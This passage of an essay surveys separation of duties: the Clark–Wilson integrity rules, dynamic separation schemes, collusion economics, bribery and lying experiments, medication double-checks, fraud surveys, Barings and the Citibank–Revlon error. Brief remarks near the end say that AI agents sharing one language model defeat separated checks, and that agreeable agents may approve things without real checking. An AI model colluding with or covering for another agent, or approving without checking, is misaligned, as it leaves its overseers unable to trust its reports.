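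#### The certifier may not run what she certifies

Under rule E4, only the person who certifies procedures may change the lists that say who can run them and on what data. That person may not run them herself. Without this rule, a programmer could write a payment program with a hidden branch that pays her cousin, certify it, and start it. (Constitutions that keep the drafting of laws apart from their execution have a similar arrangement.)

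E4 also prevents users from passing on their permissions, which capability systems allow. This makes it much easier to answer Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's question of whether a user could ever gain a given right. Only the certifier can change the list, so if we trust her and leave her out of the analysis, we can answer the question by reading the list.

But a great deal then depends on the certifier. De Koning found that most mid-sized computer systems made it hard to divide the most critical functions, so one system manager or security officer could have too much responsibility. A firm could restrict what that person can do or have someone regularly review the log of their actions, but he thought neither was easy.

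The workshop's participants called the model a useful first approximation but found that it was not completely consistent or complete. Some of the rules overlap. The group that studied auditing argued that E2 already covers E1, and that C3 and E4 are ways of carrying out E2. Participants also pointed out that records can become invalid for many reasons, while the model covers only how to keep valid records valid. A firm that discovers a false entry needs a procedure for repairing invalid records.

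### Separating people by invoice instead of by job

Clark and Wilson's paper implies static separation, which forbids anyone from ever holding two conflicting permissions. If entering invoices conflicts with verifying them, an employee who may do one may never do the other. Nash and Poland objected in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) that offices don't work this way. When invoices pile up, a purchasing officer with nothing else to do will help the clerks enter them, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one himself. But an officer doesn't verify an invoice she entered herself.

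Nash and Poland proposed a rule that lets a user carry out a step on an item if she has permission for that type of step and has carried out no other step on the same item. This is a form of dynamic separation, which lets people hold conflicting permissions but forbids them to use both on the same item. A purchasing officer could enter invoice 301 and verify invoice 302, as long as somebody else verified 301.

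To enforce this, the computer must keep a history of each item. Nash and Poland would attach a label to every invoice with a space for each type of step. Each space is first marked to show either that nobody has carried out the step yet or that the step isn't allowed for this invoice. When an officer verifies the invoice, the computer writes her name in the space and then blocks her from doing anything else to that invoice. If someone later changes the price, the computer can clear the verifier's name and require a new verification. Nash and Poland reported that the method was simple and required few resources in practice.

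Their example is also relevant to a dispute over whether military systems can enforce the Clark–Wilson rules. Theodore Lee had argued that labels could do this if designers added integrity labels and a few partly trusted programs, and at the workshop he and others presented ways to do it. But Lee's labels represent roles, so a label that lets purchasing officers both enter and verify invoices can't stop an officer from verifying an invoice that the same officer entered. A computer built for secrecy can still support the policy, but only with an additional mechanism that checks individuals and items.

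Static separation needs no history, but it has a loophole. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, illustrates it with an example. Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. The firm then moves him to another job, where he can authorize payments but can no longer order goods. He can now authorize payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. The firm could close the loophole by clearing his open orders before moving him, or by keeping a history for those orders.

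Li and colleagues also warn that the term "dynamic separation of duty" can be confusing. In the US standard for the many systems that group permissions into roles, it means that a user may not activate two conflicting roles in the same session. Bob can still log in as a buyer, place an order, log out, then log in as treasurer and pay for it, completing the whole purchase alone without breaking the rule. Because the rule limits the damage he can do by accident in any one session, Li and colleagues classify it as a form of least privilege.

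### A check that carries its own history

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, had already proposed a notation for histories of this kind. Each record carries an expression that lists the steps the record must go through and the role that may carry out each one. As people complete the steps, their names replace the roles, so the expression becomes a history.

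Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, illustrates it with a check. A clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the check. The expression requires these to be three different people. It changes as follows:

| Step | At the start | After approval | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | any clerk | Tom | Tom |
| Approve | any supervisor | Dick | Dick |
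| Issue | any clerk | any clerk | Harry |

If Tom tries to issue the check after Dick has approved the voucher, the computer finds Tom's name in the history and rejects the request. Tom can still issue checks for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

The idea comes from paper forms, which carry their signatures with them. In a typical database, the history sits in a separate audit trail that the computer doesn't consult before allowing the next step. Sandhu moves the relevant part into the record itself. That is practical for a voucher, which is finished after perhaps a dozen steps. But a bank account may go through hundreds of debits and credits, and a firm with a few dozen clerks can't find a new one for each entry. Sandhu therefore lets nobody change an account directly. The balance changes only as a side effect of issuing a check, and the voucher has already ensured that different people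 carried out the steps. The account itself records little more than who opened and closed it, but the computer can use that to stop someone from approving checks on an account they opened.

According to Sandhu, Clark and Wilson had come to believe that dynamic separation was very difficult to achieve and should at most be optional. The simplicity of the check it requires is a good argument against their view, since the computer only has to compare one name with two or three others that it needs to keep anyway.

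### A bank device that broke the rules

Nash and Poland also tested the Clark–Wilson rules against the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to protect payment instructions sent by telex, fax or telephone. A clerk typed in the details. Two officers then checked them on the screen, and each entered a password to approve them. The device then calculated an eight-digit code from the instruction and a secret key. The receiving bank could recalculate the code to confirm that nobody had altered the message.

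The device could recognize up to twelve officers, divided into Green and Yellow teams, and every payment needed approval from one officer on each team. Each morning managers activated one or two officers per team, so that two people planning a fraud couldn't count on being on duty together.

The RGL250 met several of the rules. It recorded every instruction with the names of the officers who approved it, as C4 requires. No instruction could get its code without both approvals, which satisfies C2 and E1. It also satisfied E4, because opening the case erased the memory and the keys, so nobody at the branch could alter the procedures. But it failed E3 because it didn't require the clerk to enter a name or password, so anyone could type in a payment. For the same reason, it fell short of even the Orange Book's low C1 rating.

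Several thousand of these devices were in use, and banks' internal and external auditors widely accepted them. Nash and Poland concluded that either the criteria were inadequate or all these banks were misguided, and they sided with the banks. In such offices the officers answer for the accuracy of what the clerks type, so the officers' identities matter much more than the clerk's.

Their explanation is reasonable, but acceptance by auditors is weaker evidence than a record of losses, which they don't give. Without a login, the device can't identify who typed the instruction, so a Green officer can enter a payment himself and then approve it, which means that the process guarantees the involvement of only two people, although it appears to involve three.

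### How many people a rule really requires

Li and colleagues define a policy for guarantees of this kind. For a task that needs *n* permissions, the policy requires that at least *k* users be needed to hold them all, which means that no group of *k* − 1 users together holds every permission. Their example is Clark and Wilson's purchase, which needs four permissions: to order goods, record the invoice and match it to the order, confirm that the goods came, and authorize payment. They require at least three users to cover the four permissions, and also that nobody can both order goods and authorize payment.

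The simplest way to enforce such a policy is to limit how many of the permissions each person may hold. If nobody may hold *t* or more of the *n* permissions, each person holds at most *t* − 1. A group of *m* people then holds at most *m*(*t* − 1) different permissions. To cover all *n* they need *m*(*t* − 1) ≥ *n*, so *m* must be at least *n*/(*t* − 1), rounded up to a whole number.

For the four permissions in the purchase:

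- If *t* = 2, each person may hold one permission, and the task needs 4/1 = 4 people.
- If *t* = 3, each person may hold two, and it needs 4/2 = 2 people.
- If *t* = 4, each person may hold three, and it needs 4/3, which rounds up to 2 people.

No value of *t* gives three, so a firm that wants exactly three people has to specify which permissions exclude each other. Li and colleagues do this with roles. In their example, Warehouse confirms deliveries, Accounting handles invoices, Finance authorizes payment, and either Engineering or Quality can order goods. Alice belongs to Warehouse and Finance, while Bob belongs to Accounting and Quality. Neither can both order and pay, but together they hold all four permissions, so two people can complete a purchase when the policy requires three. The firm can prevent this by forbidding anyone to hold more than one of the Warehouse, Accounting and Finance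 roles, which forces three people to take part. It also has to forbid anyone in Finance to belong to Engineering or Quality.

Rules about which roles a person may combine work only if the roles themselves keep conflicting permissions apart. If an administrator creates a "purchasing manager" role with all four permissions, one person with that role can carry out the whole purchase without breaking these rules.

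#### Why checking can be hard

Checking whether a firm meets its policy means looking for a group of *k* − 1 users who together hold every permission. Li and colleagues proved that this problem is coNP-complete. If such a group exists, naming it quickly proves that the firm breaks its policy. But nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof treats each user's permissions as a set and shows that a fast method would also solve the set-covering problem, a well-known hard problem that asks whether a fixed number of overlapping sets can cover a whole collection.

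This matters less for most firms than it might appear. When *k* is 2, the computer checks each user separately. For a European bank that Li and colleagues cite, with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, that would mean 40,000 quick checks. When *k* is 3, a naive program would have to try some 800 million pairs. But if the task needs only four permissions, a user can hold one of just 16 different sets of them, so the program can sort the 40,000 users into at most 16 groups and compare those instead. The check becomes seriously difficult when a task needs many permissions and the policy requires many people.

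Checking that users obey the rules about roles is always quick, because the computer can look at one user at a time. Li and colleagues proved that checking whether those rules enforce the policy is also coNP-complete, even if every rule only forbids a pair of roles and the policy only says that no one person may hold everything. This is hard because a permission may come with several roles, as ordering does with Engineering and Quality, so the check has to cover every combination of roles that avoids the forbidden pairs. Li and colleagues found the result surprising, since designers had relied on such rules for years without asking whether they enforced the policy. They also showed how to translate the problem into a form that existing programs solve well in most cases. The firm needs to repeat this check only when it changes what the roles can do, not each time it hires someone.

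### When nobody may finish the job

A firm could satisfy any of these policies by letting nobody authorize payments, because then no group of any size could complete a purchase. The policies set a minimum number of people for the task but don't require that the staff be able to complete it.

Sometimes a firm has too few employees to follow the rules. If a purchase has four steps and each needs a different person, an office of three can't complete it. Rules can also contradict each other. Some firms use a "binding of duty" rule, which requires the same person to carry out two particular steps, perhaps so that one employee answers for both. Suppose one person must do steps 1 and 3, one person must do steps 3 and 4, and different people must do steps 1 and 4. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but no staff of any size can satisfy all three.

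A task can also get stuck after it has started, even when there are enough staff to complete it. Sandhu lets supervisors stand in for clerks. Suppose both clerks, Tom and Harry, are out, and Dick, the only supervisor present, prepares a voucher. When Tom and Harry return, they may not approve it because they are clerks, and Dick may not approve it because he prepared it. If Dick had waited, Tom could have prepared the voucher, Dick could have approved it and Harry could have issued the check.

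The computer could prevent this by checking, before each step, that the remaining steps can still be assigned to people without breaking the rules. This check can be hard in general, for a similar reason to before. Suppose three employees may each carry out any step, but certain pairs of steps need different people. Assigning the steps is then equivalent to colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, which is another well-known hard problem. Li and colleagues use the same correspondence in one of their proofs. A purchase has only a handful of steps, so a computer can try every possible assignment.

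Nash and Poland expected that, without an approved way to proceed, staff who couldn't wait for a colleague to return would break the rules, for example by borrowing passwords. They suggested letting a second employee rerun the earlier step under her own name, much as a signature on a form can be crossed out and replaced with another. Sandhu recommends supporting this, and also letting users cancel the voucher and start again, or change only the recorded name and leave the data as they are. Whenever Tom's name replaces Dick's, the history shows Tom as the preparer of a voucher that Dick wrote. The duties are then separate only if Tom reads the voucher before he takes responsibility for it.

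### What Clark and Wilson take for granted

The induction argument depends on correct procedures, but the model doesn't explain how to certify one. Many experts at the 1987 workshop thought the hardest problem was whether a group of well-formed transactions is itself well formed. For example, one program might cancel an order correctly and another might pay an invoice correctly. If the first runs after the second has checked the order but before it has sent the money, the firm pays for filters it has just cancelled. The working group on assurance doubted that the induction was sound "for any but toy systems". Every change to the payment program also requires a new certification. De Koning worried that businesses kept changing their software while their procedures for testing and approving changes were getting weaker.

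The rules also count users by their logins, so one person with two logins counts as two users. The maker of the RGL250 suggested that in a small branch a manager could also serve as an authorizing officer, using a second identity on the device. A borrowed password has the same effect. Two people can then satisfy a policy that requires three users, and the computer's records don't show that only two were involved.

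Identifying the separate people is even harder when programs make the decisions. Some writers on auditing had argued that once a program approves checks automatically, the firm may as well have one program prepare, approve and issue them, provided that its programmer doesn't operate it. Sandhu disagreed, and would keep three programs and forbid any one programmer to modify all three. AI agents that run on the same language model would break this rule, because whoever retrains the model changes all of them.

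Finally, the count assumes that the people don't cooperate. De Koning says that separating the steps of a purchase safeguards the data to a high degree, but notes that he has disregarded collusion. The bound *n*/(*t* − 1) gives the number of people who would have to join a fraud, but doesn't measure how hard they would be to recruit. Participants at the workshop thought that this difficulty depended on how much the people differed in motives and abilities. They ranked having two employees type in the same data among the weakest forms of separation, and recommended research into how to measure the strength of separation.

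## Collusion and lax checking between people

Separation of duties forces a thief to find an accomplice, so it deters theft better when accomplices are harder to find. Part of the difficulty is financial. Suppose an employee can steal 100 and has a 20% chance of getting caught. If caught, she loses the money and pays a penalty of 300, which includes the cost of losing her job. Her expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so the theft is worth attempting if she cares only about money.

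Now suppose the firm splits her job, so she needs a partner to steal. They share the money equally, and each faces the full penalty. Each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 = −20, so neither should go ahead. The theft pays only if they can take more than 150, whereas she could profit alone from anything above 75. With *n* equal partners, a chance *p* of getting caught and a penalty *F* for each, the theft has to exceed *npF*/(1 − *p*) to be profitable, which here is 75*n*. Splitting the job therefore deters thefts between 75 and 150 but not larger ones.

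This calculation assumes that the partner fears the penalty and wants a share of the money. It also leaves out the risk that the partner will talk. The result changes a good deal with the details:

| Arrangement | Each thief's expected gain from stealing 100 | Theft pays above |
|---|---|---|
| One thief | 20 | 75 |
| Two partners, each facing the full penalty | −20 | 150 |
| Two partners who split a single penalty of 300 | 10 | 75 |
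| Two partners, where the risk of betrayal raises the chance of getting caught to 30% | −55 | 257 |
| Two partners, one of whom is the checker, which lowers the chance to 5% | 32.5 | 32 |

If the partners split one penalty, as when the firm only makes them repay a fixed sum, needing an accomplice doesn't deter theft. An accomplice who helps out of friendship, or signs without reading, doesn't need a share, so the thief's own expected gain is 20 again. The last row is worse still for the firm, because the thief recruits the person who would have caught her and gains more than she would have made alone if that person had been honest.

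### Paying the supervisor to keep quiet

Economists have mostly studied that last case. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; published as an article in 1986) models an organization with three levels. For example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The owner can't judge the parts himself, so he hires an engineer to test a sample and report the number of faults. If secret payments are impossible, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage, which gives her no reason to lie, and pay the worker less when she reports more faults.

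But suppose a bad report would cost the worker 50. The engineer earns the same whatever she writes, so both gain if the worker secretly pays her less than 50 for a clean report. The owner could try to outbid the worker by giving the engineer 50 for each bad report. But if the worker and engineer have agreed in advance to pool their pay, a bad report only moves 50 from one to the other, and the worker has no reason to be careful. Tirole concluded that in this example the engineer is useless at any wage and the owner shouldn't hire one.

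The example is extreme because the owner has no other evidence. Tirole pointed out that the owner can tie the engineer's pay to something related to quality, such as how many parts customers send back, if he can observe it. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) found that even a report nobody can verify is valuable if the people colluding keep information from each other. An engineer who doesn't know what a clean report is worth to the worker may ask for too much and lose the deal.

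A worker can also pay the engineer not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this kind of collusion to Tirole's model and found that the owner can ignore it when supervision takes little effort and is likely to find something. Otherwise, the engineer may be glad to be paid for skipping the work.

Tirole thought most hidden payments in real organizations aren't money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied a Paris accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers, so managers learned little from them. People can trade favours more easily when they expect to keep working together. Tirole saw this as a reason to use supervisors who don't stay long, such as consultants and civil servants who move between posts. The banks that activated different officers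 on their payment device each morning had a similar idea.

Another possibility is to split the supervisor's job. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) considers government regulators whom a company might win over. It finds that dividing the monitoring among several regulators could reduce the harm, even without assuming that any of them is public-spirited. A single regulator who knows both a water company's running costs and its building costs can offer to keep quiet about both. Two regulators who know one figure each have less to sell, and they compete with each other. Laffont and Martimort showed that this competition makes collusion cheaper to prevent when the regulators make corrupt offers that the company would accept whatever its circumstances. Their model divides the means of monitoring as well as the tasks, so the result gives little support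 to having two supervisors read the same file.

### Two officials and one bribe

Many organizations recommend the four-eyes principle as a defence against corruption. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, could find neither a theoretical analysis of whether it works nor any data. He tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich, in a game whose instructions never mentioned bribery:

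1. A briber has 12 units of money, worth five euro cents each, and can offer any number of them to an official. The experimenter triples the offer.
2. The official can accept the tripled sum. If she rejects it, she keeps only the original amount and the rest goes to the public.
3. An official who has accepted can do the briber a favour. This costs her 4 units, gives the briber 16 and takes 24 from the public. She can also keep the bribe and do nothing, which costs the public only 4.

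Either four other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders stood in for "the public". The same people played together for ten rounds. Since no court will enforce a corrupt deal, an official who cares only about money should keep the bribe and do nothing in return, at least in the last round. In earlier rounds she may do the favour in the hope of another bribe.

Some officials decided alone and others in pairs. If a pair disagreed, each saw the other's choice and both chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. After that, either could block the deal.

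Officials who decided alone completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. Pairs completed 47% when each member received the full tripled bribe, and 42% when they had to split it. If two officials had decided independently, each at the 25% rate, both would have agreed to about 6% of the deals.

The veto failed because the people who held it chose not to use it. When the two members of a pair disagreed at first about doing the favour, they went on to do it in 73% of cases if each received the full bribe, and in 53% if they split it. Schickora classified the 132 statements in the pairs' messages. Just over half were about how to earn more in the long run, for instance by keeping the briber's trust. Only 12% mentioned the harm to other people, and in most of those cases the deal went ahead anyway.

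Pairs were also shrewder about which bribes to reward. They did favours for large bribes more often than lone officials did, and seemed to do them less often for small ones, so the briber learned to pay more. Schickora attributes this to two people being better than one at working out a profitable strategy, which in this case was a corrupt one.

Having to split the money lowered the proportion of completed deals, as expected from the calculation at the start of this section, but only from 47% to 42%, and the difference is only weakly significant. But bribers offered more to pairs who had to split the bribe, and deciding together had a much larger effect than splitting the money.

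The game leaves out several things that might make a second official useful in a firm. The officials paid a fixed cost of 4 units instead of risking punishment, and they had nobody to report each other to. Both profited from the same bribe, and neither had a separate duty to check the other. There were also only 28 pairs. The result is good evidence against relying on the more honest of two people to prevail when they share the same decision and the same stake in it, but much weaker evidence about a treasurer who gains nothing from the buyer's fraud and could lose her job over it.

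Other experiments don't settle the matter. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side. This made no difference when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper, found no significant difference between pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate and pairs who couldn't. If that held up in larger studies, the conversations in Schickora's experiment would matter less than he suggests. Lambsdorff, in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, uses the four-eyes principle as one of six examples in discussing anti-corruption measures that critics consider costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

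### Lying for a partner

In Schickora's game two people jointly decided whether to be corrupt, but in a purchase the firm pays when records from different people agree. *Corrupt Collaboration*, Weisel and Shalvi's 2015 study of students in Germany, used a game closer to a purchase. Player A rolls a die in private and reports the number. Player B sees A's report, then rolls in private and reports too. If the two reports match, each player earns that number in euros. If they differ, neither earns anything. Each pair played twenty rounds.

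Honest players would report matching numbers, or doubles, in one round out of six. The pairs reported them in 81.5% of rounds, nearly five times as often. (The abstract gives this as "489% higher", which should be 389%.) Half of the B players reported a double in all twenty rounds.

Weisel and Shalvi varied the payments, with twenty pairs in each version, and also had 36 people play both roles alone:

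| Arrangement | Average doubles in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 3.3 |
| A earns the value of the double, B earns €1 whatever happens | 8.3 |
| One person plays both roles | 11.0 |
| A earns the value of the double, B earns €1 for any double | 12.2 |
| A earns the value of the double, B earns €6 for any double | 15.3 |
| Both earn the value of the double | 16.3 |

People lied more in pairs than alone, although the second player, B, could easily have stopped the lying by reporting what the die showed. Paying B a fixed amount, as Tirole's owner would pay the engineer, cut the number of doubles by about half, but that was still more than twice as many as honest reporting would produce. These B players gained nothing from lying and A had no way to pay them, so they apparently lied as a favour to a stranger.

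That weakens the assumption that an accomplice must be paid. It is also relevant to AGA's claim that people hesitate to ask others for help with wrongdoing, because nobody in this game had to ask. An A player who reported six every time was making an obvious suggestion to their partner. When both players earned the value of the double, five A players did this, and all five of their partners reported a double in every round. Only five of the other fifteen B players did.

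Weisel and Shalvi repeated parts of the experiment in the United Kingdom with similar results, and doubling the payments made no difference. But even then, nobody could earn more than £12 in a round, and nobody could be caught because the rolls were private. The game shows that many people will confirm a partner's false report when the sums are small and they are safe. We can't infer from this how many storekeepers would sign for an imaginary delivery worth $12,000 with their name on the receiving report and an auditor due in March.

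### Why a checker might not look

*Deterrence versus intrinsic motivation* (Schulze and Frank, 2003) reports a corruption experiment run with and without a chance of detection. Monitoring deterred some people from corruption but destroyed others' intrinsic motivation to be honest, so it could reduce or increase corruption overall. A firm that adds a weak check might therefore lose some honesty and gain little deterrence.

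The checker also has to get along with the people she checks. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task in which they could misreport their results for money, and assigned each a leader who could verify the report. Participants judged leaders who checked less often to be more moral, competent and trustworthy, and entrusted them with more money in a later game. In a second study, this benefit appeared when the cheating was collaborative but not when it came at the leader's expense. A supervisor who approves her staff's expense claims without checking them may be popular for it, even if she takes no bribe and doesn't know that any of the claims are false.

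### Double-checking medicines

Most errors in a firm's payments are honest mistakes, and the best evidence on whether a second person catches them comes from hospitals. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Both nurses want the patient to get the right dose, so collusion is not a concern, but the second nurse may still miss a mistake.

Suppose a child weighs 12 kilograms and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, or 180 milligrams. The first nurse mistakes the child's weight in pounds, 26, for kilograms and calculates a dose of 390 milligrams. She tells her colleague, "He's 26 kilos, so that's 390," and the colleague multiplies 26 by 15 and agrees. This is a primed check, in which the checker hears the first person's answer, or information that suggests it, before doing her own work. In an independent check, the second nurse would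 look up the weight and prescription herself and calculate the dose before the two compared answers. She would probably get 180. Even an independent check fails if both nurses read the same wrong weight in the child's chart.

Suppose a nurse working alone gets 20 doses in 1,000 wrong. A checker who catches nine errors in ten would leave 2. If priming lowers her catch rate to three in ten, 14 get through. If the first nurse also relaxes because she knows that someone else will check, and makes 30 errors instead of 20, then 21 get through, one more than with no checker.

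Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors. They rated only three of the studies as good. One found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Only three reported whether they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so we can't tell from the review whether two-person checks fail in general or whether hospitals mostly tested weak versions.

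In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The observers recorded the kind of check made, and a reviewer who didn't know which kind it was compared each dose with the patient's records. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made a primed check for 3,296 of them and an independent check for only 36. The other 231 had an incomplete check or none.

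Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors where the policy required a double-check. They estimated that double-checking lowered the odds of an error by 11%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. They had only 36 independent checks, too few to say much about how well those work. The average check took more than six minutes, so every 1,000 checks took over 100 hours of staff time without a clear benefit.

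Nurses also chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses for which the policy didn't require it. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these doses than for the ones they didn't double-check. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided that a check is worthwhile. But these checks weren't randomly assigned, and nurses who ask for a second opinion may be more careful to begin with.

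The hospital studies are more realistic than the laboratory games because they follow trained staff doing normal work with real consequences. They give the firm good reason to doubt a checker who rereads an invoice while the clerk explains it. They provide little evidence about fraud, because nobody in them was trying to get a wrong dose past the checker. They also provide little evidence about the storekeeper, who counts boxes that the buyer has never seen. The firm can keep that count independent by leaving the quantity off the storekeeper's copy of the order, so he doesn't know how many filters to expect.

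### Checks that work without fear or loyalty

Deterrence works only on someone with something to lose. An employee who has already booked a flight to a country that won't extradite him faces almost no penalty, so almost any theft is profitable, even if he has to share it. An AI agent has no salary to lose and can't go to prison. The threat of a penalty can still deter the people who set it up or instruct it, but a person who controls both the agent that proposes a payment and the agent that approves it may need no human accomplice. A person might also refuse to join in, or might report the others, out of motives that an agent may not have.

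Checks can also weaken because people want to help or please each other. People in these experiments lied to help a partner, and they thought better of leaders who didn't check. A checker with no wish to please anyone might be stricter than a colleague, but AI agents may not fit that description, since developers train many language models to be agreeable to their users.

An independent count depends less on any of this. It can expose a short delivery even if the storekeeper doesn't fear punishment, as long as he looks in the boxes, reports what is there without first learning the expected number, and doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the buyer, as two copies of one language model might.

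## Records from banks, auditors and deployed software

The players in the dice games ran no risk of getting caught, but fraud investigators deal with employees who risked their jobs, and sometimes prison, for much larger sums. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about such cases every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with total losses of more than $3.4 billion.

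### What fraud examiners report

Nearly half of the frauds involved more than one person, and those frauds cost more:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Lower quartile of losses | Median loss | Upper quartile of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

Much of the increase comes from having more people to share the money. If two thieves split $125,000 equally, each gets $62,500, only a little more than the $55,000 a typical lone thief takes. In a group of three or more, an equal share of the median loss is at most $108,000.

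ACFE suggests that groups steal more partly because they can get around controls more easily. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if separation of duties were working. If needing a partner deters mainly small thefts, the two-person thefts that still happen will tend to be large. Rank could also explain some of the difference, since the figures for group size don't adjust for it. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees.

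Many accomplices don't work for the firm; 48% were employees, 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. Losses were higher when the accomplice was a vendor or customer than when it was another employee. A firm can have three people check a purchase before the bank pays for it and still have nobody check what the storekeeper accepts from the supplier's driver.

ACFE also asked examiners to name the main weakness that allowed each fraud. They blamed a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. A firm that lacks controls can add them, but another approval step does little to stop a manager who can tell the approver what to sign. The examiners made these judgments after the fact, when it is easy to see which control would have helped.

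None of the answers in the ACFE survey was "one person held conflicting duties". Separation of duties is also missing from the 18 anti-fraud controls in ACFE's regional tables, which range from codes of conduct to rewards for whistleblowers. So the survey provides a good deal of information about accomplices but doesn't measure how much separating duties reduces fraud.

It does have data on penalties, which we assumed in the earlier calculation of a thief's expected gain. Employers fired 68% of the perpetrators and referred 54% of the cases to law enforcement. Owners and executives received no internal punishment in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for employees and 2% for managers. If senior people are less likely to be punished, penalties will deter them less, whether or not they need a partner to steal.

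These figures cover only detected frauds. Each examiner reported only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and only if the investigation was finished and they were reasonably sure who did it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and a typical fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. We don't know whether undetected frauds involve more accomplices or fewer. An additional accomplice might reveal the fraud, but also leaves one fewer honest colleague who might notice it.

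### Offices too small to divide the work

In organizations with fewer than 100 employees, the median loss was $126,000, slightly more than the $123,000 in organizations with 10,000 or more. A small firm has much less money to absorb such a loss, and often has too few people to give each job to a different person.

With only two employees, the firm has to pair the jobs carefully. If one orders the filters and matches the invoices, and the other receives the goods and releases the payments, neither can single-handedly put together a complete file for a shell company. The firm should avoid pairing ordering with receiving, because one person could then commit that fraud.

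A firm with a single bookkeeper can't divide the work, so it needs compensating controls, which are checks that make up for the missing separation. The owner could get statements directly from the bank, check them for suppliers she doesn't recognize, and count the stock without warning. ACFE found that surprise audits were associated with a 50% lower median loss from fraud, though organizations that carry them out may be better run in other ways.

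The owner could also require the bookkeeper to take two weeks off while someone else does the books. A bookkeeper who hides a missing customer payment by crediting that customer with the next payment that arrives has to keep doing this, and a stand-in won't know to continue. Refusing to take vacations and being unwilling to share duties are two of the four warning signs that ACFE associates with the longest frauds. For each of the four signs, the median fraud lasted at least 18 months.

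Compensating controls mostly detect theft after the money is gone, and 56% of the organizations in the survey recovered nothing. These controls also depend on who does the checking. An owner has little reason to steal from a firm that is entirely hers, but a director with business partners or lenders might, and the bookkeeper cannot stop him.

### Barings and the missing back office

Some large organizations fail to separate duties even though they have enough staff to do so. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that administrators took over Barings, a London merchant bank, on 26 February 1995 after the discovery of trading losses at its Singapore subsidiary. Nick Leeson, the subsidiary's general manager and head trader, had been making unauthorized trades for more than two years. Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank* puts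 the loss at £827 million on 27 February, rising to £927 million after the bank's positions were closed.

The official inquiry published its findings that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Finance Train's *Barings Bank*, a training site's summary of the report, lists the lack of separation between the front and back offices as one of the risks. A front office makes trades, and a back office confirms them with the other party, makes the payments and keeps the records. Leeson was in charge of both throughout.

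Running the back office as well as trading made it easier to conceal losses, just as a storekeeper who also keeps the stock ledger can more easily hide missing stock. A trader who loses £10 million can hide the loss only if the bank's records don't show it. Independent back-office staff would notice that the payments they were making didn't match the profits he was reporting, but a trader who runs the back office can decide what it reports.

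The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reported that Eddie George, governor of the Bank of England, knew of no evidence that Leeson had benefited personally. If he had not, the usual argument for separating duties, that a thief would have to share his profits with an accomplice, hardly applies. An independent back office would have helped mainly by keeping its own figures.

A separate settlement clerk in Singapore would have needed a boss other than Leeson, perhaps in London, who was willing to act on what she found. If she had reported to Leeson, he could have told her what to enter.

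It isn't clear that Barings had such a person. Opening a House of Lords debate in July 1995, Lord Eatwell cited the inquiry's list of causes, which included "a total management failure at Barings" as well as the concealed trading (Hansard, 1995). The case is strong evidence that combining the two offices allowed one person to hide very large losses, but weaker evidence that separating them would have saved the bank, because managers who had missed so much else might also have ignored a clerk's warning.

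### Three approvals for the wrong payment

Citibank had plenty of separation when it made what the trial court in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* called "one of the biggest blunders in banking". The bank was acting as agent for the lenders on a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, and intended to send them about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, matching the principal that Revlon owed. It happened as follows:

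1. Citibank had to enter the principal in its loan software, Flexcube, but meant to direct it to an internal "wash account" so that the money stayed in the bank.
2. Flexcube sent every payment out of the bank unless someone overrode this default, as Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains. To override it, the employee had to check three boxes and enter the wash account's number in each field.
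3. The maker, who entered the transaction, used only the field labelled PRINCIPAL.
4. A checker reviewed the entry and an approver authorized it, under a "six-eye" procedure that required three people. JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed* quotes the court's finding that all three wrongly believed the PRINCIPAL field was enough.
5. The payments went out, and the bank discovered the error the next day.

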